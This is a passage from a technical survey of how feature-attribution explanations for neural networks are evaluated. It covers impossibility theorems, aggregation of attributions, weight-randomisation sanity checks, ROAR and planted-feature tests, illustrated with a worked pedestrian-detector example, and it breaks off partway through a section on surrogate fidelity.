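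Tomsett and colleagues told developers not to rely on one score, and the advice has changed little since. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting attributions, recommends using several scores and publishing the disagreements between them. For the detector, that would mean reporting the infidelities of 2/7 and 1/7 alongside 0 and 1/6, and stating which cues the evaluator removed to get each pair.

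## What theorems say about single and averaged attributions

Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change. For the pedestrian detector, the attribution that scores best on infidelity depends on which cues the evaluator removes. Several groups have proved limits on whole classes of attributions, including averages, so a better method or an average of several may not resolve such conflicts. Averaging provably improves some scores, though, and the improvement has an exact formula.

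### What an attribution leaves open about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences are unreliable for a class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients: that raising a feature with a positive attribution would raise the output, and that the output ignores a feature with a zero attribution. If the model could be any member of a fairly flexible class, someone who sees only the attribution has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to changes around the input.

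The methods in this class are complete (their attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the detector used only the outline cue, and its strength could range from 0 to 2. The strength is 1 in the image to explain and 0 in the baseline. Model A's score is twice the strength. Model B's score rises in a straight line from 0 at strength 0 to 2.2 at strength 0.9, then falls by 2 points per unit of strength, so it is 2 at strength 1 and 1.8 at strength 1.1. Both scores go from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, so every complete method gives the outline an attribution of 2 in both models, even though a slightly clearer outline would raise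 A's score and lower B's.

To make this general, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a statistical test. There are two hypotheses about how the output behaves while feature j stays within a distance δ of its present value, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user sees the attribution φ and rejects "rises" with some probability h(φ). Specificity is the probability of keeping "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when "falls" is true, each for the least favourable model that fits. A user who ignores the attribution and always rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every rule h for reading it,

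specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the δ-neighbourhood, as an all-black picture normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave as either hypothesis requires inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. The features must also take more than a few values, so the theorem doesn't cover the original yes/no detector.

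The proof generalises models A and B. However the output changes near the input, one can adjust the slope further away to produce any chosen attribution. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution φ. The user rejects "rises" with the same probability h(φ) for both, so specificity is at most 1 − h(φ), sensitivity is at most h(φ), and their sum cannot exceed 1.

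Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, in reply to the objection that model B is a worst case that training may rarely produce. The result covers the simple models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a bell curve. The proof assumes that the baseline values average zero and that their nth powers average between 1/2 and 1. Under these conditions, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and baseline values of 0.8 and −0.8, the slope is 1 and the attribution is −0.64.

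They also replied with an experiment, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The networks were small, but the worst-case objection looks weak for these two questions.

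The theorem does not limit some uses of attribution methods. If the model is linear, almost any method recovers its behaviour. A plain gradient perfectly describes the model's sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, because that is what a derivative measures. The theorem also does not affect a user who only wants to divide up the 3-point difference between the detector's outputs at the baseline and at the input, since this makes no claim about nearby inputs.

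The most general way around these limits is to run the model. To test whether changing a feature within some range can raise the output from zero to at least ε, one can sample n values from the range and look for any output above zero. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, an output that reaches ε must be above zero over at least some share p of the range, so the chance that all n samples miss it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This share shrinks exponentially as more features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, a 5% change in pixel values and a 1% change in output, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would find the effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for ten pixels, but not for every group of pixels in a camera image.

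### No attribution fits every set of changes

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods are versions of one procedure. The eight include LIME, SHAP, leave-one-out (which they call occlusion), plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Each method fits a simple model g to the original model f over a neighbourhood, meaning a way of altering the input, such as switching off random parts or adding random noise. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the difference between g and f.

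Their "no free lunch" theorem is that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood unless the original model is itself simple. Let G be the class of simple models and define

d(f, G) = min over g in G of the largest error of g on any input

The quantity d(f, G) is the largest error that the best simple model in G makes in approximating f. For any explanation g* in G, however well it fits in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood around the same input in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). One such neighbourhood is the straight line from that input to the input on which g* does worst. The largest error on this line is the largest error g* makes anywhere, and by definition no member of G has a largest error below d(f, G).

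We can calculate the limit for the detector by treating an attribution as a prediction of how far the score falls when cues are removed. Let a and b be the attributions of the head and the legs. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score, and removing both lowers it by 1, so the errors on these three removals are |a|, |b| and |1 − a − b|. These errors add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least 1/3. The attribution (2, 1/3, 1/3) is never off by more than this minimum, whereas leave-one-out can be off by 1.

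This theorem is weaker in one respect than the one by Bilodeau and colleagues, because the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may extend to irrelevant inputs, whereas they show that complete and linear methods can fail right around the input. When f belongs to G, this theorem also doesn't rule out a single explanation that is right everywhere, because d(f, G) is then zero.

The practical advice is to choose the neighbourhood before the method. Han and colleagues illustrated this by testing how well each method identified unimportant features for a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. LIME, SHAP, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly concludes that a heat-map is trustworthy only if its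 assumptions are stated with it.

### Stable explanations and useful advice

Users may also want explanations to be stable, so that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that stability can conflict with recourse, meaning advice on how to change an input to get a better decision. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever a better decision is within the user's reach, it points in a direction that leads to one. Under mild conditions, for any limit on how far users can change their inputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

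Even the function f(x) = x² is such a model. Suppose users want to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. If x is above 3/4 they have to move right, if it is below −3/4 they have to move left, and in between either direction works. The attribution must therefore be negative below −3/4 and positive above 3/4. If it has no jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though moving either way would work.

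Averaging methods does not help, because an average of attributions is itself an attribution. It can even make things worse. At x = 0, one counterfactual method might suggest moving to −1 and another moving to 1. Both suggestions work, but their average is to stay at 0. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning the whole set of workable directions instead of a single one. The conflict between recourse and stability also disappears in ordinary classification tasks where the acceptable inputs form a convex region (one without dents or holes), because every user then has a unique nearest acceptable input. Where the two goals conflict and the purpose is recourse, Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability.

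### What the user already knows about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation adds to the prediction itself. They start with all the functions the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. From these, they keep only the functions that would also have produced the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step reduces the number of possible patterns of predictions on other inputs.

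For tabular data, they prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. If a function's slope can change arbitrarily fast, knowing the slope at one point puts almost no limit on how the function behaves nearby. Gradients become informative when the rate of change of the slope is bounded. For example, if the slope is 2 and cannot change by more than 1 per unit of distance, a step of 0.5 must raise the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. SHAP likewise becomes informative for trees of limited depth.

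The negative results extend to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more is not enough. Günther and colleagues recommend giving extra information with an explanation, such as a bound on how quickly the model's output can change. They accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm when people explore data or debug code, but see a problem in safety-critical uses, where people expect to draw sound conclusions from the explanations.

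### Why an average can score better than its members

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, set themselves a narrower goal. They choose a score and look for the weighted average of existing attributions that does best on it. Their theory covers scores of the form

Q(φ) = E ‖γ₁φ − γ₂‖²

where γ₁ turns the attribution into one or more predictions and γ₂ holds the values those predictions should match. Infidelity has this form, because γ₁ adds up the attributions of the removed features and γ₂ is the actual fall in output. Faithfulness correlation does not, and neither do the deletion and insertion scores.

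Suppose there are k attributions φ₁, …, φ_k, with weights ω_i that are not negative and add up to 1. The combined attribution is φ_ω = Σ ω_i φ_i. For a given removal, let e_i be the predicted fall minus the actual fall for attribution i. Since the weights add up to 1, the error of the combined attribution is e = Σ ω_i e_i. The weighted spread of the individual errors around e is

Σ ω_i (e_i − e)² = Σ ω_i e_i² − 2e Σ ω_i e_i + e² = Σ ω_i e_i² − e²

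Solving for e² and averaging over all removals gives their Theorem 4.2, written here for infidelity:

INFD(φ_ω) = Σ ω_i INFD(φ_i) − E_I [ Σ ω_i (Iᵀφ_i − Iᵀφ_ω)² ]

The combined attribution's infidelity is the weighted mean of its members' infidelities, minus a term that measures how much their predictions differ. This term is never negative, so the combination's infidelity never exceeds that mean. The same algebra has been known since 1994 for ensembles of predictive models.

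The equal average of the detector's two attributions is (2, 0.25, 0.25). The table gives the errors on all seven removals:

| Cues removed | Leave-one-out error | Shapley error | Equal average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x1, x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x1, x3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x2, x3 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
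| Infidelity | 2/7 | 1/7 | 3/28 |

The two methods' mean infidelity is 6/28. Subtracting the diversity term of 3/28 gives the averaged attribution an infidelity of 3/28, which is lower than the better method's 4/28. Averaging works well here because the methods make errors on different removals. Leave-one-out predicts too small a fall when the head and legs are removed together, and Shapley predicts too large a fall when only one of them is removed. Infidelity squares the errors, so several moderate errors add less to it than a few large ones.

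### Finding the weights

Equal weights are rarely the best. For infidelity, let M be the table whose entry M_ij is the average over all removals of e_i · e_j, the product of the errors of attributions i and j. The combined infidelity is then ωᵀMω, and the best weights solve

minimise ωᵀMω, subject to ω_i ≥ 0 and Σ ω_i = 1

This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in the weights and the constraints are linear. M comes from averaged squares, so the problem is convex. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and standard software can find it. The minimum is at least as good as the best member, because the constraints allow putting all the weight on that member.

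In the detector, the two methods never err on the same removal, so the off-diagonal entries of M are zero. With weight w on Shapley, the infidelity is

[ 2(1 − w)² + w² ] / 7

which is lowest at w = 2/3, where it equals 2/21. The resulting attribution is (2, 1/3, 1/3), the same one that keeps the largest error down to 1/3. It still falls short of the best possible infidelity, 5/56, because that requires an attribution of 1.875 for the body outline. Both members give the outline 2, so no weighting of them can give it anything else. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the members can carry over to the combination, and recommend using a diverse set of methods.

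Attributions also need a common scale before they can be combined. For a linear model with weight w on a feature of value x, a plain gradient returns w, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns w times x. Adding the two would make no sense, just like adding a price per kilo to the amount paid. Decker and colleagues assume that scores are scaled to between 0 and 1.

Real models allow too many removals to try them all, so one has to estimate the weights from a sample of m. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is now a chance of failure), the infidelity of the estimated combination exceeds that of the best combination by at most

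C · √( 4 ln(16k/δ) / m )

where C depends on the size of the removals and of the errors. Four times as many samples halve the bound. Adding methods costs little, since k appears inside a logarithm: going from 7 methods to 14 at δ = 0.05 raises the bound by about 4%.

The bound is more useful for showing this trend than for certifying a particular explanation. In the proof, C is at least five times the largest squared error any member can make. No combination can have an infidelity above that largest squared error, so the bound adds information only when it is below that value. With 7 methods and δ = 0.05, this takes more than 770 samples. Decker and colleagues used 50 samples in their experiments, and their evidence that the weights carry over comes from fresh removals, not from the theorem.

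### Other removals and unanimous methods

The guarantee holds only for the score used to choose the weights. If the evaluator removes one cue at a time, the equal average has an infidelity of 1/24, better than Shapley's 1/6 but worse than leave-one-out's 0. The weights that were best for all seven removals give 2/27, which is worse than the equal average. For single removals, the best choice is to use leave-one-out alone.

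Theorem 4.2 also shows that a plain average beats its best member only when the diversity term exceeds the gap between the members' mean score and the best member's score. Over all seven removals, the diversity is 3/28 and the gap is 2/28, so the average is better than the best member. Over single removals, the diversity is 1/24 and the gap is 2/24, so the average is worse. Adding a poor method to a good one can therefore make the explanation worse, even though the formula always subtracts the diversity term.

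Agreement between methods does not prove that they are right either. The models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct receive the same attribution from every complete and linear method. SHAP and Integrated Gradients would therefore agree exactly on models A and B, so the diversity term would be zero and no choice of weights could change the average. The model runs used to estimate the weights might well reveal the difference between A and B if they include small changes to the input, but the user would have to look at those runs directly because the average does not reflect them.

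### Averaging over trained models

Some researchers average attributions across models instead of methods, because training the same design twice can produce two equally accurate models that rely on different features. If heads and legs nearly always appear together in the training images, one training run may produce a detector that relies on heads and another a detector that relies on legs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such closely related features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. A faithful and complete ranking would put heads above legs for the first detector and legs above heads for the second, so it would not be stable. Averaging over many training runs makes the ranking stable but leaves heads and legs tied, so the ranking is no longer complete.

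In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of using several models to learn which features matter in the data, such as which blood proteins help predict a disease. One is to calculate each feature's importance in every model and average the results. The other is to average the models' predictions and explain the combined model. They show that the error in the estimated importance depends mainly on how far the models' predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Averaging the predictions reduces this shortfall for common error measures, while averaging the importance scores does not, so they recommend explaining the combined model. With Integrated Gradients, both methods give the same result because it only adds and averages slopes.

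Neither approach is much use to a safety reviewer who has to assess one finished detector. If the detector in the car relies on heads, an average that ranks heads and legs equally hides the dependence that the reviewer needs to test.

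## Attribution tests with a known answer

For an ordinary trained network, nobody has a correct attribution to compare the others with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Experimenters can partly solve this problem by changing the model or its training data. For example, if they replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, they know that an explanation of the network ought to change. They can also delete the features that an attribution ranks highest and retrain the model, or design a task in which only one object in the image determines the label.

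### Randomising the learned weights

After training, the pedestrian detector's formula has a weight of 2 for the outline and 1 for the larger of head and legs. Suppose we replace these weights with the random values −1 and 3. The score at the input (1, 1, 1) is now 2, and the Shapley attribution changes from (2, 0.5, 0.5) to (−1, 1.5, 1.5). A method that gives 1 to every cue in the picture would return (1, 1, 1) both times, so it cannot be describing what the detector learned.

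*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, applies this idea to image networks. They computed attribution maps for a trained network, then randomised its layers cumulatively from the output towards the input, recomputing the maps at each step, until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, this took 17 steps. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They compared each new map with the original using the rank correlation of the pixel values (with and without their signs), the structural similarity index (SSIM), and the edge directions in the two maps.

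Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps did not change, however much of the network was random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero wherever the gradient passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, also failed.

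For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, and the rank correlation stayed high when the comparison ignored signs. When the comparison included signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The two measures can also disagree for the detector. With random weights of −2 and −1, its Shapley attribution is (−2, −0.5, −0.5), which has the original sizes but the opposite signs. In images, an outline can also remain visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With an all-black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution in any network, so a white digit on a black background can show up in the map whatever the weights are.

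In the second test of the same study, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a digit. The digit also stayed visible in the Integrated Gradients maps, which an analyst could therefore have mistaken for legitimate explanations. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If an explanation stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses, it did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

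### When a correct map should hardly change

The weight test assumes that a trained network and a random one should have different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, doubt this for standard datasets. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a network that can read digits and one that has learned nothing may both respond mainly to the digit. The two maps would then be similar, and both could be correct. In causal terms, the task affects both the trained model and the test pictures, which confounds the comparison. Their corrected test averages over the tasks t that an image x could belong to:

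Λ(x) = Σ_t Pr(t | x) · [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ]

Here S is the attribution map, M_t is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The second task was to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. On whole digits, Guided Backpropagation's maps for a network trained on this task differed clearly from its maps for a random network. The method therefore depends on what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. This only partly answers the original criticism, because a developer with an ordinary single-object dataset could still get much the same map from a trained network and a random one.

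*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that the weight randomisation test's ranking of methods conflicts with other evidence. When the researchers covered image regions with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation was much better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients at identifying the regions that affected the output. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, were also much better. Yet these methods do worse than gradients on the weight randomisation test. Binder and colleagues found two causes of this conflict.

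One is that noisy maps score well. The SSIM of two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the values in a patch of each map, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero. If C is small compared with the variances, the factor is then close to zero, and the maps count as very different. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore pass easily. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may account for part of their good result.

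The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not depend on a pixel, no version of g can use that pixel, and a faithful map has to give it zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised every layer above the twelfth in VGG-16, another image network. In the LRP maps, a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish stayed relevant. Some networks change even less because they have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer. In ResNet-34, for example, randomising a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent the network.

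Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking or rejecting methods by how much the maps change.

### Revised tests and current practice

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages the attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, which removes much of the noise. Their efficient version randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the maps directly. It calculates

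( ξ(ê) − ξ(e) ) / ξ(e)

where e is the original attribution, ê is the attribution for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values. Entropy measures disorder, and the expectation is that the explanation of a random network will be more disordered.

The revisions changed the rankings. In the smooth version, gradient-based methods lost the most, and the largest SSIM difference between methods on VGG-16 shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. In the efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original finding. The explanations from all ten methods changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all ten pass a test that requires only some sensitivity to the weights.

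Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. One of the two revisions scored highest in every setting, though once by only 0.001. The efficient version can also miss a change in the explanation, because a histogram doesn't record which feature has which value. If randomising the detector changed its attribution from (2, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 2, 0.5), the entropy would stay the same and the score would be zero, even though the largest attribution had moved to a different feature.

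Researchers still used the test in 2026, mostly as a minimum requirement. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies it to Aurora, a weather forecasting model. The attributions weakened as the randomisation moved from the output towards the input, and collapsed completely once it included the encoder and the initial input processing. This fits the argument that the lower layers preserve much of an attribution map. *GeoXplain* calls passing the test necessary for trustworthy attribution but insufficient for scientific validity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes the same view of both randomisation tests.

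*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after full randomisation but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the same criticism but randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16, and it treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. One of its methods, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps. This may not be a failure, because all the convolutional layers were intact and it is hard to say how much a faithful map should have changed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that methods that modify the backward pass show this stability because their maps add up the weights of the active neurons, and these sums stay aligned with the input even when the upper layers are random.

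The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the conclusion. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies a network that produces its own maps, the maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means that two maps are proportional. However, the most important tenths of the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is uninformative for smooth maps without negative values. For example, (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) rank three features in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

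A failure is therefore most serious when the whole network is random, several measures agree that the map stayed the same, and the image contains more than one object that could have mattered. Developers have little reason to look for faults in a model with a method that fails under those conditions. Passing is much weaker evidence, since random noise can pass too.

### Removing pixels and retraining

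Images with missing pixels look unlike the images a model was trained on, which can distort scores computed without retraining the model. Hooker and colleagues address this with ROAR (Remove And Retrain). They rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a loss of accuracy should mean that the replacement removed useful information. A larger loss gives the attribution method a better score.

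A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the original network had not been trained on pictures with missing pixels.

The first test of the procedure used artificial data in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label. Features were removed in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

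On real photographs, the common methods did worse than chance. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, averaged over five networks, on ImageNet and on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs:

| Pixels removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Birdsnap accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | 66.65 |
| Random 90% | 63.53 | 38.12 |
| Top 90% by edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 |
| Top 90% by gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 |
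| Top 90% by Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 |
| Top 90% by Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 |
| Top 90% by SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 |
| Top 90% by VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 |

Part of the poor result comes from ranking by signed values, which puts a pixel with a large negative gradient last even if the output depends on it heavily. Squaring the attributions before ranking brought the three basic methods slightly above random. The methods in the last two rows use 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, without the squaring, did no better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well. Klein and colleagues found no substantial improvement in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad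 in their own comparison.

The method also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight attribution methods at five removal levels with three repeats each, which takes 120 training runs. It uses the small images of CIFAR-10 because doing this on ImageNet would have taken more compute than was available.

### The retrained model is a different model

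An attribution is supposed to explain one network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks. Suppose heads and legs always appear together in the training images, and the detector in the car relies only on heads. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to heads. If an evaluator removes the heads and retrains, the new detector can learn to use legs and lose no accuracy, so the faithful attribution gets a poor ROAR score.

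Hooker and colleagues discuss this limitation, arguing that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably informed the original model. If it doesn't fall, either the original model did not use those pixels or other pixels carry the same information. They recommend removing pixels at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would show where the last of a redundant group disappears. This detects redundancy in the data but doesn't show which of the redundant features the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

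A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label that always equals the first. Some models rely on the first feature and others on the second, and a faithful attribution ranks the feature the model uses higher. ROAR removes the higher-ranked feature and retrains the model. If the model used the second feature, the first remains, and the retrained model can still predict the label perfectly. An attribution that always ranks the first feature higher contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing the first feature always reduces the retrained model to guessing.

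The shape of the removed area can have the same effect with images. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels without using the model: scattered at random, or in a single randomly placed rectangle of the same area. On CUB-200, another bird dataset, accuracy after removing half of each picture was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with a rectangle. Scattered removal loses little information, as Yeh and colleagues pointed out, but a rectangle may cover the whole bird.

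Blurring an attribution map makes the removed pixels clump together, but it cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet Song and colleagues found that a standard Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported that smoothing the maps of its proposed method brought the method's ROAR result up to those of two methods with smoother maps. The effect may also help explain the ROAR results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

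A successor called ROAD, for Remove and Debias, changes the removal step because the shape of the removed area can leak information about the class. A retrained network could still recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole, for instance. ROAD remains sensitive to blur, and blurring the maps improved its score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues suggest reporting how blurry the maps are alongside any ROAR score. In their data, blurriness alone accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy between attribution methods.

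ROAR is thus better suited to finding which pixels a dataset does not need than to checking an explanation of a finished detector. If a method does worse than random removal, the result still needs explaining, but redundancy, signed rankings and scattered pixels can all produce it even when the attribution is correct.

### Planted features and known logic

A planted-feature test trains the model to rely on a feature the experimenter has chosen. To test an attribution method for the car, engineers could add a small yellow sticker to every training image that contains a pedestrian and to no others. After training, they would show the model stickers without pedestrians and pedestrians without stickers. If the alarm goes off only for the stickers, the model relies on them, and a faithful attribution map has to highlight them. This check is essential because the model may have learned both cues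 or ignored the sticker.

Yona and Greenfeld ran a test of this type alongside their criticism of weight randomisation. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or no shape to each picture of a handwritten digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Each network reached 99% accuracy. Both used the same pictures, so a good map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did this.

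Yona and Greenfeld repeated the test with photographs. Each picture placed two images in random positions, the first from a group of five classes, such as espresso or banana, and the second from another group, such as baboon or payphone. The label was always the class of the first image. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 network on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, the maps for this network highlighted only the image that determined the label, while the maps for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning highlighted both. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original weight test, thus gave correct maps in both experiments.

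The evidence is limited to two methods and to example maps judged by eye. The correct answer is also less certain in the photograph test than in the digit test, because the network is wrong on nearly a quarter of the pictures and may sometimes have used the other image. Even in the digit test, the experimenters know only which object matters, not which part of it, so a map that highlighted a whole rectangle would pass even if the network recognised the rectangle by one corner.

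When a model is built from a known formula, we know what it uses. The pedestrian detector is such a model, but knowing its formula doesn't determine a single correct attribution, because leave-one-out and Shapley values divide the credit differently. The clearest test is to add a cue that the formula ignores, such as the sticker. Leave-one-out and Shapley values with a fixed baseline both give the sticker exactly zero credit, and any method that gives it credit is wrong about which cues the formula uses.

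The version of SHAP that uses the expected output given the known features can fail even this test. Suppose a model scores an image 1 if it contains a head and 0 otherwise, and half of all images contain both a head and legs while the rest contain neither. The expected score is 0.5 when no features are known, and learning that either cue is present raises it to 1. Each cue therefore gets an attribution of 0.25, even though the model never uses legs. The 0.25 for legs is an error if the attribution is meant to show what the model uses, but not if it is meant to show what the cue reveals about the model's output, so the experimenter has to decide which is meant before scoring the test.

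Once that is settled, a failure in such a simple setting is strong evidence against the method. If it misses a sticker that alone triggers the alarm, there is little reason to trust it with a network that combines many faint cues. A pass is much weaker evidence that the method will work on the network in the car. The planted object is usually compact and separate from the rest of the picture, whereas a real shortcut might be the lighting or the road texture, spread over every pixel. A real network may also have several redundant cues, and attribution methods disagree most in such cases. Engineers can make the test more realistic by planting the shortcut in a copy of their own network, trained on their own camera images, and by trying diffuse and redundant shortcuts as well as stickers, but the copy is still a different model from the one in the car. Only a study with people can show whether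 someone looking at the map would notice the shortcut.

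## Testing surrogates and examples against the model

Deleting pixels and randomising weights can test an attribution because an attribution gives each feature a number. Surrogates and examples support different claims, so they need different tests. A surrogate is supposed to make the same decisions as the original model. An influence estimate predicts what would happen if a training item had been missing, and a counterfactual predicts the decision for one changed input. Prototypes suggest, more vaguely, that the model treats a new case like certain typical ones.

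### Agreement for the wrong reason

With f as the model and g as the surrogate, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write fidelity, the share of a stated set of inputs on which the two agree, as

fidelity = 1 − mean over x of ℓ(g(x), f(x))

Here ℓ is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. The formula does not use the correct answers, so a surrogate has to reproduce the model's mistakes too.

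High fidelity does not show that the surrogate uses the same features as the model. Suppose the pedestrian detector's images sometimes contain a zebra crossing. The detector ignores crossings and raises an alarm only if it finds a body outline together with a head or legs. An engineer tries the surrogate rule "alarm if there is a zebra crossing" on 1,000 street images:

| | Crossing in the image | No crossing |
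|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 475 | 25 |
| Detector raises no alarm | 25 | 475 |

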